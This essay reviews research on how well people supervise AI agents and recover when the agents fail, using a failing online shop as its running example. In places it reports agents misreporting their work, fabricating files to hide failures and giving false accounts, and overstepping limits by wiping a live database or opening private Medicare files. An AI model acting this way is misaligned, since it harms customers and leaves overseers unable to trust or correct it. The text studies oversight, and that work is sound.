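The altitude display that helped the air traffic controllers showed where the aircraft were, regardless of what the aid recommended. The closest equivalent for the failing website is a graph of disk use and the server's own record of commands. Neither depends on the agent's explanation, so either can show that it is wrong. For example, an engineer who sees that the disk is full has a reason to reject a recommendation to restart the server.

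The engineer still has to look at the graph and know what it means. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary but argue that they aren't enough, because supervisors need the same critical skills to use explanations that heavy use of agents may weaken. They suggest asking supervisors to record their own decision before they see the agent's, which would also address the generation effect.

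Software could do some of the checking. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose that interfaces flag any claimed result that no action in the log verified, such as "all tests pass" when no test ran. But their study shows that this is hard to automate. They had a language model judge the same 99 claims they checked by hand, and it accepted 37 of the 63 for which they had found no support.

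## How supervising an agent differs from the experiments

In most of the experiments described so far, an aid stopped working or gave wrong advice about one well-defined task, and the participant had to cope alone. An agent can fail in more ways, and its supervisor has more ways to recover. Some of these differences suggest that the lumberjack effect will be worse for supervisors than it was for students, while others suggest it will be milder or absent.

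### Sorting failures by their cause

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson sort automation failures by cause. In an elementary failure, part of the automation itself breaks, for example through a programming error or a loss of power. In a systemic failure, something the automation depends on goes wrong, such as a sensor that supplies false data, or the automation meets conditions its designers did not plan for. In a breakdown of human-automation interaction, the design doesn't suit the people who use it, perhaps because the system has modes they can't see. Human and organisational mistakes, such as switching the automation off by accident, are a separate category.

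Skraaning and Jamieson want experimenters to test more of the failures that happen in real workplaces. The failures they call systemic include automation that hides a broken component, as happened on Air Transat Flight 236. The shop's agent does something similar when it restarts the server every night, which hides the fact that the database is filling its disk.

Loft objects that the categories overlap. A programming error that makes an aid give misleading advice, for example, could be an elementary failure or an interaction breakdown. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that they grouped failures by mechanism, not by their effect on the operator. They count hidden modes as interaction breakdowns because designers usually hide them on purpose, whereas flaws in the automation's logic are unintentional.

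That distinction is more useful to an accident investigator than to a supervisor. An engineer looking at a pointless restart can't tell whether somebody intended the behaviour, and needs to do the same things either way. Endsley adds that there is no evidence people respond differently to the categories. Jamieson and Skraaning concede this, and say they are now studying how nuclear operators respond to systemic failures.

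Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated vehicles and used the taxonomy to classify 93 failure events that experimenters had chosen. They counted 82 as interaction breakdowns, in which the car entered an unexpected or hidden mode, and 22 as takeovers that an elementary failure could have caused. Only two studies used a systemic failure. These counts total more than 93, so some events must have fitted more than one category, which supports Loft's complaint.

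The count also shows that, at least in driving research, hidden modes are studied more often than a sudden, unexplained loss of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson had suggested that researchers almost always study the latter. But an agent that relies on a dozen other programs has many opportunities for systemic failure, the kind with the least evidence.

van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, propose four categories of their own. They also point out that operators mainly care about what the automation does for them, and see any loss of support or wrong behaviour as a failure, whatever its cause. For a supervisor, it therefore makes more sense to sort failures by what they can see.

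### Four failures on one night

Suppose the ordering site fails again because the database has run out of disk space. The agent could fail in at least four ways.

| What the agent does | What the engineer sees | Closest earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stops before it repairs anything | The agent is offline and the errors continue | Return-to-manual experiments |
| Restarts the server and reports success | A message that the fault is fixed | Experiments with wrong advice |
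| Deletes old order records to free disk space | A working site | None of the experiments above |
| Trusts a disk monitor that stopped updating last week | A sensible explanation for the wrong fix | Accidents caused by false sensor data |

The return-to-manual results from 2014 apply most directly to an agent that stops working. Even then, they may overstate the harm, because the engineer can often restart the agent or use a different one, while the students in Berlin had no second aid.

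If the agent reports success despite a failure, the engineer first has to discover the problem. The robotic arm experiment comes closest, because the arm kept moving after its path control failed and no alarm sounded. But the arm was visibly off course, whereas an agent can give a false account of its work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on "tool hallucination", in which a model invents a tool or misstates what a real one returned, and tests in which agents fabricated files to conceal a failure. Return-to-manual experiments leave out the time it takes to discover such a failure, so they probably understate the harm.

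Agents can also do things nobody asked for. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 press report about a coding agent that wiped a company's live database and then gave a false account of what it had done. In the shop's case, deleting order records frees disk space, so the errors stop. An engineer who checks whether the repair worked will find that it did, and may not learn about the missing records until a customer asks for a refund. To catch this failure, the engineer has to ask what else the agent changed. Students in the life-support experiments had no reason to ask that, because the aid's job was to repair faults in one system.

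The degree of automation doesn't reflect this risk, because it doesn't depend on what an agent can access. An agent that can only restart the web server and one that can also delete database records are both at (2, 2, 2, 2) if they diagnose, choose and act without asking. Taking away the second agent's permission to delete records would make its failures less harmful without lowering its degree of automation.

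An agent can reason soundly from false data. The monitor's outdated reading shows the disk is 40% full, so the agent rules out the database and restarts the server. A display of the agent's reasoning would make this look right. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that designers should concentrate on showing people the automation's state and behaviour, including when it works as designed but still causes a safety event. That would help the engineer only if the interface also showed how old the disk reading was.

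It isn't clear that more automation makes this last failure worse. An engineer working by hand from the same monitor would also rule out the database. The engineer might notice that the reading hadn't changed for a week, but so might a well-designed agent.

### Recovering without doing the work by hand

Return-to-manual performance matters only if the supervisor could do the agent's work by hand, and some agents now take on tasks too long for that. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though METR later reduced its figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at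 16 hours or more, but considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Sixteen hours of work takes an engineer two working days, so if an agent spends the night moving the shop to a new database and gets it wrong, the engineer can't redo the work before customers arrive. At the 50% horizon, the agent fails half the time on tasks of that length.

The engineer might run the task again, but that may not help. Three attempts would all fail only one time in eight if each had an independent 50% chance of success. However, the 50% is calculated across many tasks, and an agent may fail at one particular task every time. If the instructions don't mention that two of the shop's programs still need the old database, a second attempt will probably go wrong in the same place.

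Undoing an agent's work requires a saved copy and a record of what changed. Restoring last night's copy of the database brings back deleted order records, but it also removes any orders customers have placed since. The engineer can't choose the right copy without knowing when the damage happened.

An engineer who gives the agent better instructions doesn't have to carry out the repair, but still has to work out why the move failed to know what the instructions should say.

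A loss of manual skill should matter less for supervisors than it did for participants in the experiments. The 2012 experiment suggested that the harm came from handing over execution. If that's right, supervisors who can always have an agent carry out the repair may lose little. A loss of understanding still matters, because the supervisor has to decide whether to try again, undo the work or rewrite the instructions.

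An outage at the company that runs the language model is an exception. It would stop every agent that uses the model at once, including any the engineer might have used for the repair. The engineer would then have to work by hand, like the students in the return-to-manual experiments, and the task might be too long for one person to finish that way.

### Time pressure and harm that can't be undone

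Much of the earlier research comes from settings where people have little time. The Halden crews had to close a block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant, and drivers can take more than 40 seconds to regain control when a car's automation fails without warning. A developer reviewing an agent's code can often spend an hour reading before anything happens. That may be long enough to rebuild the awareness a driver never has time to regain, although the experiments above don't show how much awareness reading can restore.

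The engineer with the failing site has less time. For a fault that keeps customers from ordering, the loss is roughly:

orders lost = orders per minute × (minutes until someone notices + minutes to repair)

Suppose the shop normally gets ten orders a minute. An engineer working without an agent responds to the alert in five minutes and repairs the site in 40, so the shop loses 450 orders. If an agent instead restarts the server, closes the alert and reports success, and nobody looks for two hours, the shop loses 1,600 orders even though the engineer's repair takes the same 40 minutes. An experiment that measured only repair time would show no harm from the agent.

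Other harm happens at once and can't be reversed. Mitchell and colleagues list unauthorised payments and the release of private data among the things agents might do. Once a customer's address is public, it makes little difference how well the engineer recovers. The supervisor can help only before the action, when they approve it or decide what the agent may do without approval. The most relevant older results for these cases are those on errors of commission.

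Mistakes do less harm when the work can be reversed. If an agent writes faulty code and a reviewer rejects it before release, only some time is lost. The same supervisor with the same degree of automation could therefore face a large lumberjack effect for payments and almost none for unreleased code.

### Several agents at once

Automation can free people to watch the situation more closely, as it may have done in Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment. Endsley notes that this benefit disappears when people also have other tasks. Someone who supervises five agents has four others to attend to while watching any one of them.

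*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) describes stock exchange traders whose job changed from making trades to monitoring automated ones. The traders couldn't follow the trades in real time, so they monitored them at a more general level. Interpreting that information also took effort, and they missed more trades while they did it. A supervisor who reads a one-line status for each agent may have the same trouble.

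Agents that work together can also fail when one doesn't pass on information that another needs, as Mitchell and colleagues describe. Suppose one of the shop's agents moves the order records to a new disk and another, without that information, wipes the disk because it seems unused. Each agent's action might look reasonable on its own, so an engineer who checks the agents' logs one at a time could miss the mistake.

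More agents can also mean more chances to catch a failure. Cooke argues in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* that researchers should look at how a whole system of people and machines responds when automation fails. A colleague or a second agent might notice the wiped disk even if the engineer doesn't. But if both agents use the same language model, the second may make the same mistake as the first.

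Failures also happen more often when one person supervises several agents. If an agent fails silently once in 100 tasks and does ten tasks a day, its supervisor faces a silent failure about every ten working days. With five agents, that becomes about every two working days. This could keep the supervisor alert, but only if they discover enough of the failures to learn from them.

### Failures that are rare and depend on the situation

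Loft criticises a design common in experiments, including his own, in which the aid fails a fixed number of times at random moments, so participants can learn only how often it fails. In aviation and defence, he has seen people learn when automation is likely to fail, because its reliability depends on the situation.

In the same way, the shop's engineer might learn that the agent is good with memory faults and bad with databases, and check it more carefully when a database is involved. The engineer would then be better prepared than a student who faces random failures. But this knowledge may become outdated, because a new version of the language model can fail in different places.

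Most experiments also show each participant several failures, and people who notice the first often handle the next one better. Loft says only a few studies have used a single failure, including experiments that Vanessa Bowden and colleagues published in 2023 and 2024. He thinks researchers need to study rare failures more because people increasingly work with automation that almost never fails.

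Two air traffic control experiments from the University of Western Australia, where Loft works, show how much this can matter. In one, reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students each completed three half-hour scenarios. Half had an aid that highlighted aircraft flying towards the same point at the same altitude, including pairs that would narrowly miss each other. The other half had an aid that resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft higher. Both aids missed the same six of the 30 conflicts.

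Students with the highlighting aid resolved the missed conflicts faster, as the lumberjack effect predicts. The aids stayed on throughout, so the response times include the time students took to notice that the aid had missed something. However, the aids failed on one conflict in five, which gave students plenty of reason to keep checking.

Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students every three minutes how busy and tired they felt and how much they trusted the aid. Students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they felt busier or more tired than usual, but more when they trusted the aid more than usual. Complacency would have the opposite effect to the one found for trust, but the group's earlier study had found that rising trust slowed people down. Because these results conflict, it would be premature to use a supervisor's trust in an agent as a warning sign.

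In the other experiment, 192 participants had one or both kinds of aid, and the automation failed only once for each of them. The table compares how many people in each group missed the failure, using the group that had only the resolving aid as the baseline.

| Aids provided | What failed | People who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | Comparison group |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points more |
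| Both | Resolving only | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Both | Both | 15 percentage points more |

The first two rows show the opposite of the lumberjack effect, because people with the less automated aid were much more likely to miss its failure. The researchers suggest that these participants relied too much on the highlighting to tell them where to look. That may also explain why the less automated aid did better in the experiment with six failures, where students could learn that the highlighting was incomplete. The two results don't directly contradict each other, though, because the earlier one is about how fast students responded and this one is about how many people missed the failure.

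People who had both aids noticed that the resolving aid had failed 23.6 seconds sooner, on average, than people who had only the resolving aid. If the groups were the same size, the 8-point difference in misses amounts to about four people, so the gain in speed is more impressive.

For the shop, this suggests keeping a simple alert that reports site errors regardless of what the agent does. If the agent applies the wrong fix and the alert keeps sounding, the engineer has a good chance of noticing. If the alert and the agent both depend on the same broken monitor, the engineer may be worse off than with no alert, because its silence suggests that the site is working.

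Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether the supervisor catches them. A supervisor who misses several might take a break or get more training. The planted errors would also mean that supervisors see failures more often, although people could learn to recognise the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

### Whether using agents wears down the supervisor

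The differences so far concern a single night, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that there is also a slower effect, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer." People who use AI systems a great deal get less practice at looking for evidence and considering other explanations, so they become worse at judging the system's work. Someone who is new to a task may never learn to do it well. Experts are vulnerable too, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer has an agent write code in an unfamiliar language.

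Supervising an agent may also create a feedback loop. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, they may train the agent to produce whatever gets approved. Tired supervisors approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the agent would learn to write more of them, and its mistakes would become harder to spot. This could not happen in the earlier experiments, because the aid did not learn from the people who used it. The loop is a hypothesis, and the paper has no measurements of it.

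The evidence for the loss of skill is also indirect. It includes developers' own accounts of losing focus, and a study that found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. Weaker connectivity during essay writing doesn't show that someone supervising an agent will be slow to notice a problem such as a full disk.

Simkute and colleagues made a related argument about generative AI two years earlier, when most of the tools suggested text or code and didn't act on their own. They describe a shift from producing work to evaluating it, which leaves people less aware of what they are working on. Programmers in the studies they review said they had trouble finding errors in generated code because they hadn't written it, as the generation effect would predict.

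One of those studies compared Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, with ordinary autocomplete. Programmers using Copilot more often failed to finish their tasks, and they were no faster when they did finish. Copilot didn't improve routine performance, so this result doesn't fit the lumberjack pattern. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the programmers' comments about unfamiliar code are probably a better guide to working with agents than their completion times.

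Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines and autocomplete. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, which requires the user to keep track of a plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt, and that training models to reason better can make tool hallucination more common.

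This reply shows that adapting to agents is harder, but people may still be able to do it. In earlier experiments, people checked an aid more carefully once they had seen it fail. Whether supervisors adapt may depend on how many of an agent's failures they discover, and failures that the agent reports as successes hinder this kind of learning the most.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that no display can cure the fatigue of approving requests all day, in reply to the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They want employers to schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. Working without AI would help directly if supervisors lose skills through lack of practice. It would do less for a supervisor who can still do the work but doesn't know what the agent changed last night.

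The remaining objection is that training will make agents reliable enough to need no human oversight. According to the paper, this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and training on people's preferences can't correct an agent if those people no longer judge its work carefully. In any case, greater reliability wouldn't refute the lumberjack claim, which is about how people cope with the failures that remain.

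### The case that the old results are a poor guide

A sceptic could still doubt that experiments with pilots and life-support systems apply well to agents, because in many of those experiments the participant was the main safeguard against a failure. Software teams have other safeguards. Automatic tests can reject faulty code before a person reads it, a team can release a change to a few customers first, and a developer can usually go back to the previous version in minutes. If these safeguards catch most failures, the supervisor's inattention may not matter much.

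This argument has some support in human factors research. Jamieson and Skraaning's caution about laboratory results extends to applying one industry's findings to another, and so to applying control room findings to a software team. The same caution covers findings of no effect, so the lack of an effect among licensed nuclear crews is no reason to expect that supervisors of agents will be safe from it.

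A supervisor who reviews an agent's code after it is written doesn't have to notice a brief signal or keep track of a constantly changing situation, because the code stays the same while they read it. People do both of these badly when they monitor a machine for hours. On this view, the danger is more a matter of careless reading than of lost situation awareness, and smaller code changes and a second reviewer should help.

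The argument is strongest for work that someone can test thoroughly and reverse completely. But tests catch only the problems someone thought to check for, so the shop's tests may confirm that customers can place an order without confirming that last year's orders still exist. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, both may depend on the same wrong assumption.

Undo also depends on someone discovering the failure in time. If the shop keeps backups for 30 days and nobody notices the missing order records for six weeks, the engineer can no longer restore them. People have less reason to check for such failures when the agent has been doing its ordinary work well.

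Mitchell and colleagues accept these safeguards. They recommend automatic checks for properties that need no judgement, and they want agents to finish a logical unit of work and present the changes together for review. But they disagree with the sceptic about the reviewer. If reviewers become careless over time, the safeguard weakens just as people come to depend on it. They propose watching for signs of this, such as reviewers who spend less time on each change while approving as many as before. Reviewers who had become more skilled would do the same, so an employer would also need to know how many faults they miss.

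## What studies of people supervising agents have measured

A researcher testing the lumberjack effect on agent supervisors has to vary how much the agent does, measure how well the work goes while the agent is right, make the agent fail, and then measure how well people recover and how much they understand. Researchers did parts of this in 2025 and 2026, but apparently never all of it in one study. Three experiments compared more automation with less, but none included both agent failures and a measure of situation awareness.

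People also use the word "oversight" for several different abilities. A supervisor can miss an error, notice it but fail to repair it, or lose the skill to notice and repair errors after months of relying on the agent. Suppose the shop's agent restarts the server when the database disk is full. An engineer who reads the agent's report and goes back to bed has missed the error. An engineer who sees the full disk but can't free space without deleting orders has noticed the error but failed to repair it. An engineer who could have done both two years ago, but has left all database work to agents since then, has lost the skill.

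The lumberjack effect predicts that people repair failures less well after working with a more automated agent. The return-to-manual results from 2014 are directly relevant, because when an aid has plainly stopped, the person has no hidden error to discover. The explanation based on situation awareness also predicts more missed errors, though the evidence for that was weaker. Neither predicts what happens to skill over months, a concern Bainbridge raised, since the experiments lasted hours or days.

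Both predictions are about a difference between more and less automation. If supervisors miss half of an agent's errors, their employer has a serious problem, but only a study that also tests a less automated agent can show whether they would have caught more errors with it.

### An agent that people could correct at two points

The largest experiment to vary the degree of automation is *Plan-Then-Execute*, in which Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent wrote a plan for each task and then turned each step into an action, such as a bank transfer. It ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old language model.

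The researchers divided the participants into four groups of about 60. The first group had to accept whatever the agent did. The second could edit the plan, the third could approve or change each action before the agent took it, and the fourth could do both. The table shows how often each group ended with a correct result.

| Task | Agent's plan | No control | Edit the plan | Check each action | Both |
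|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages don't differ significantly, but the results on some individual tasks do. The currency plan put two transactions into a single step, and the agent could take only one action per step, so it always skipped a transaction unless somebody split the step. Only people who could edit the plan ever got this task right. The trip plan was fine, but the agent then tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Checking each action helped on this task, and editing the plan made no difference.

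Each kind of control therefore helped with failures at the stage where it applied. This complicates the question left open in 2014 of whether the harm begins when automation chooses an action or when it carries the action out. Approving an agent's plan for moving a database gives an engineer a chance to catch a bad plan, but not a wrong command halfway through the move.

The results seem to fit the lumberjack pattern when the group with no human control is compared with the group with both kinds of control. More automation went with better results when the agent was right and worse results when it was wrong. On the alarm and flight tasks, which the agent handled well alone, the average success rate was 96.5% with no human control and 86% with both kinds. On the currency and trip tasks, which it handled badly, the rates were 3% and 17.5%.

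But people in the group with no control couldn't intervene, so their results can't show how well they would have recovered. In the older experiments, participants with the most automated aid still had to take over when it failed. Part of the pattern is also unavoidable, because a person can't do worse than a success rate of zero and has very little room to improve on 98%.

Results from the groups that could intervene are more useful. Even with both kinds of control, 87% of participants failed the currency task and 78% failed the trip task. These failure rates don't distinguish people who missed the problem from people who saw it and couldn't fix it.

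Answers about trust suggest that many people missed it. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, 89% and 80% said they trusted the currency plan, although it never led to a correct result for them.

*Plan-Then-Execute* counts trust in any flawed plan as a mistake, which is too strict. By that standard, 79% of the group with no control were wrong to trust the credit card plan, but trusting it was reasonable because it led to a correct result 78% of the time.

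Human control also made some results worse. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 edited at least one, and on average their edits made the three correct plans worse. On the alarm task, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not check the actions. Participants who were more involved also reported a higher workload. These results are evidence that automation helps in routine operation, at least on simple tasks that the agent can already do.

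### Coding with an agent, and then without it

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub Copilot with OpenHands, a coding agent. Copilot suggests code and answers questions, but the programmer has to run and test the code. OpenHands edits the files, runs the code and tries to fix what doesn't work. The 20 participants were students who used Copilot regularly and had never used a coding agent. They spent 40 minutes with each tool on the same type of problem, such as fixing a bug in an existing program.

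Participants solved 25% of the problems with Copilot and 60% with the agent (p = .02). Those who succeeded spent an average of 25.1 minutes of their own time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent. This is a clear gain in routine performance, but the comparison of times is weaker than it looks, and three of the four authors list an affiliation with All Hands AI, which develops OpenHands.

The time comparison covers only people who solved the problem, about five with Copilot and 12 with the agent, given these success rates. Chen and colleagues also timed the two tools differently. They counted every minute with Copilot but left out the minutes when the agent worked alone. With those minutes included, the agent took 27.9 minutes, so it freed up people's time without finishing sooner. People in the experiment had nothing else to do with that time, while the shop's engineer would probably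 start on another job.

The researchers picked problems that existing agents had not solved, so people who succeeded with OpenHands may well have corrected it along the way. But the researchers didn't plant any errors, and without knowing which errors a participant could have caught, nobody can work out what share they missed.

The experiment measured awareness only through participants' opinions. Although 55% said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, the average rating did not differ significantly from neutral (p = .07). One participant had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file.

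In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested understanding directly. They had 54 computer science students build a browser game, a variant of noughts and crosses in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half of the students used an agent that edited their code and showed them each change. The others used a chatbot that could give only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

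After up to 50 minutes of programming, the students answered 12 questions about their own code, most of which they could no longer see. They then had 20 minutes to add features to the game, such as a reset button. Everyone could use only the chatbot for this, so students in the agent group had to work without their agent. Of the recent experiments, this one comes closest to measuring return-to-manual performance.

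Students with the agent finished the first version faster and met more of its requirements than students with a chatbot, but they understood their code less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations (p < .002). If scores were normally distributed, the average chatbot user understood their own code better than about 79% of agent users understood theirs.

The questions correspond roughly to Endsley's three levels of awareness: which elements the code contained, what a piece of code was for, and how changing a given line would affect the game. Agent users did worse on every type except the last. This is a puzzle for the lumberjack account, because an engineer repairing a failure probably most needs to predict the effect of a change.

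Students who wrote the code remembered it better than students who read it, which fits the generation effect. But agent users also finished sooner, and spending less time with their code could explain their poorer recall.

Approving an agent's edits more carefully may not close the gap with chatbot users. Students who accepted the edits one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, still less than the average chatbot user. Those who let their next prompt accept the edits automatically answered 62% correctly. The two groups had only seven and six students, respectively, and the careful group had also scored higher on a web programming test beforehand.

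After losing the agent, the agent users did slightly better than the chatbot users at adding features, although the lumberjack account predicts that they would struggle. They did so with only a five-minute warm-up, while the chatbot users had already worked with the chatbot for the whole first task.

The agent users started with better code, though, and when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this, the result reversed. If two students' first versions both met 13 of the 15 requirements, the adjusted analysis predicts that the one who used the chatbot would do better at extending the game. The adjustment is open to question, because a student who meets 13 requirements with only a chatbot is probably a stronger programmer than one who does it with an agent. The analysis also adjusts for the earlier programming test, which should remove some of that difference in skill but perhaps not all.

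The unadjusted result is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to use agents, because better starting code is part of what the agent provides. The adjusted result comes closer to measuring the lumberjack effect, which concerns whether the agent left the person less able to cope. The experiment gives stronger evidence that handing over the work reduces awareness than that people then recover worse. Because the agent never failed, the experiment can't show whether anyone would have noticed a failure.

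Both coding experiments compare a tool that mostly recommends with an agent that acts. The agent took over more of both choosing actions and carrying them out, so neither experiment can show whether the harm begins when automation starts choosing actions.

### Noticing an error and repairing it

Other researchers keep the agent's autonomy the same and study how people deal with its errors. In the first of the three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each participant ran three web tasks at once, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One participant was ordering a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

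The same study shows why it matters to count noticing an error separately from repairing it. The three participants who noticed the guessed aquarium price still didn't reach the correct answer. In a different task, someone noticed an error in a list of recipes and decided it was acceptable. Experiments that score only the final result would group all four with people who never noticed a problem. Three people are too few to estimate how often repair fails.

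The design of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) comes closer to separating them. Participants wear eye-tracking glasses while they complete six programming tasks with an agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's work has no defect in one task, an obvious defect in another and a silent defect in the third. The researchers distinguish how carefully people think they checked, what they did to check, and whether they identified and dealt with the defect.

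This lets researchers find people who feel thorough and check a lot but still miss the defect, like the students in Berlin who opened every reading and followed the wrong diagnosis. But the last measure still combines noticing with repairing, so a participant who never sees the silent defect gets the same result as one who finds it and writes a fix that doesn't work.

Participants also receive feedback after the first round, which may make them check more carefully in the second. But all the conditions use the same kind of agent, so the design can't show whether people would check less if the agent did more.

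People supervising agents that click and type on a screen may not see an action in time. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied such agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with hidden terms or default settings that favour the seller. The agent's plan appeared on one side of the screen and its live actions on the other. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

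Participants in that study sometimes avoided a manipulation without recognising it as one, so an experimenter who looked only at the outcome would wrongly credit them with good supervision. The reverse happened in the aquarium case, where people recognised an error and still got the wrong answer.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of several ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than how well they corrected them. If that holds generally, restricting an agent would reduce the number of failures without making the supervisor better at dealing with the rest. Under the lumberjack account, people who keep a larger share of the work should also recover better. But oversight methods can also differ in ways unrelated to the degree of automation, such as when the agent pauses.

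### What supervisors do at work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives a fuller picture of how people repair an agent's mistakes. It is based on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers, 12 of whom used agents every day. All three researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft. Mitchell and colleagues drew on this study for the shortcuts they describe.

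Most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They set limits beforehand, worked out a plan with the agent, and reviewed the result. Some noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers could manage without watching because they had split the work into small pieces that the agent finished quickly.

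Experimenters assign people a degree of automation, but these developers chose how much to hand over based on what they could check and what was at stake. One read every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. If supervisors give an agent more freedom mainly where failure would do little harm, high automation could do less harm in practice than an experiment suggests, though supervisors could also misjudge where it is safe to give that freedom.

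The developers had trouble fixing problems even after finding them. One said that an agent that had gone off course didn't recover when given the right information, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Another wanted to change just a font size and spent a lot of time figuring out code they hadn't written. Each time an agent fixed a mistake, developers felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

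These difficulties fit the lumberjack effect, but they would also arise if agents' code were just hard to read. Developers have long found it hard to change other people's code. The interviews had no comparison group using a less automated tool, and people are unlikely to remember errors they never noticed.

A second set of interviews, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), covered how software practitioners decide what to let agents do. One said that following an agent too closely would turn them into "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it. Another had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. In the life-support experiments, people became more cautious after seeing their own aid fail. If other people's stories have the same effect, supervisors may be less complacent than their own run of successes would make them, at least about the kinds of failure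 that make the news.

Usage data covers far more people but records less about each one. Anthropic's data shows that users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts and that experienced users interrupt more often, but it doesn't show how many errors people missed. Suppose two engineers each interrupt their agents ten times in a month. If one agent made 12 mistakes and the other made 100, the first engineer may have caught most of their agent's mistakes and the second very few, but the usage records would look the same.

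The comparison between new and experienced users doesn't test the effect of automation either, because users choose how much freedom to give the agent and experienced users also know it better. Experienced users may interrupt more because they have become better supervisors, because they give the agent harder work, or because they approve fewer actions beforehand and so have more left to correct.

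Some field data measures routine performance. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite an analysis by Sarkar in which organisations that used the agent in Cursor, a code editor, merged 26% more changes into their shared code than organisations that didn't. A merge means only that someone accepted the change, so a faulty change that a reviewer misses raises the figure as much as a good one.

Incidents can't test the trade-off, because testing it requires knowing how many similar tasks agents did at each degree of automation, how many went wrong, and how well people recovered. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files, and the company learned of it only in August. There is no less automated agent to compare it with, so the case can't show that more automation caused the delay. Collecting more cases doesn't solve the problem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 incidents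 by whether the agent had low or high autonomy and compares the form that each type of failure took. The paper draws no conclusion from the number of incidents in each group, because its collection contains only failures that became public. An error that a supervisor caught and reversed within a minute would seldom become public, so the collection probably lacks the best recoveries.

### The five questions, study by study

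The table sets out what the main studies measured.

| Study | Varied the degree of automation? | Measured routine performance? | Included agent failures? | Measured recovery? | Measured awareness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plan-Then-Execute* | Yes | Yes | Yes, flawed plans and wrong actions | Partly, where people could intervene | No, only trust |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | None planted | No | Only self-ratings |
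| Balepur and colleagues | Yes | Yes | None planted | Partly, by taking the agent away | Yes, questions about the code |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | No | Partly, judgements of correct answers | Yes | Only in the earliest study | No, only confidence |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | No | Includes tasks without a defect | Yes, silent and obvious defects | Yes, but combined with noticing | Partly, through eye tracking |
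| Dhanorkar and colleagues | No | No | Only as people recalled them | Only as people described it | Only as people described it |
| Anthropic's usage data | No | No | Not identified | No, only interruptions | No |

Researchers who compare tools mostly come from software engineering, where the usual question is whether people get more done, so they have little reason to plant failures. Researchers who do plant failures want to improve the display or understand how people check, so they hold the agent constant. The lumberjack effect depends on how the tool people use and whether it fails combine, so a study that varies only one of them can't detect it.

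Balepur and colleagues found that people understand less when an agent does the work, but the study did not record how its students handled an agent's errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people miss many of an agent's errors, but those people might have missed as many with a less automated agent. The two results together therefore do not establish the lumberjack effect. They leave untested the link between lower understanding and worse recovery, which was also the weakest link in the older research.

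### Losing skill over months

Losing skill differs from losing track of the current situation. An engineer who has lost track can catch up by reading the logs, but one who no longer knows how databases work can't. Balepur and colleagues similarly distinguish understanding one's own code from learning that can be applied to new problems. They cite a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin as evidence that AI tools built to complete tasks can interfere with learning new skills.

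*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested this with logic puzzles, which participants solved alone, then with simulated AI help available on request, and then alone again. People asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. The harm seemed to come from help that replaced people's own reasoning.

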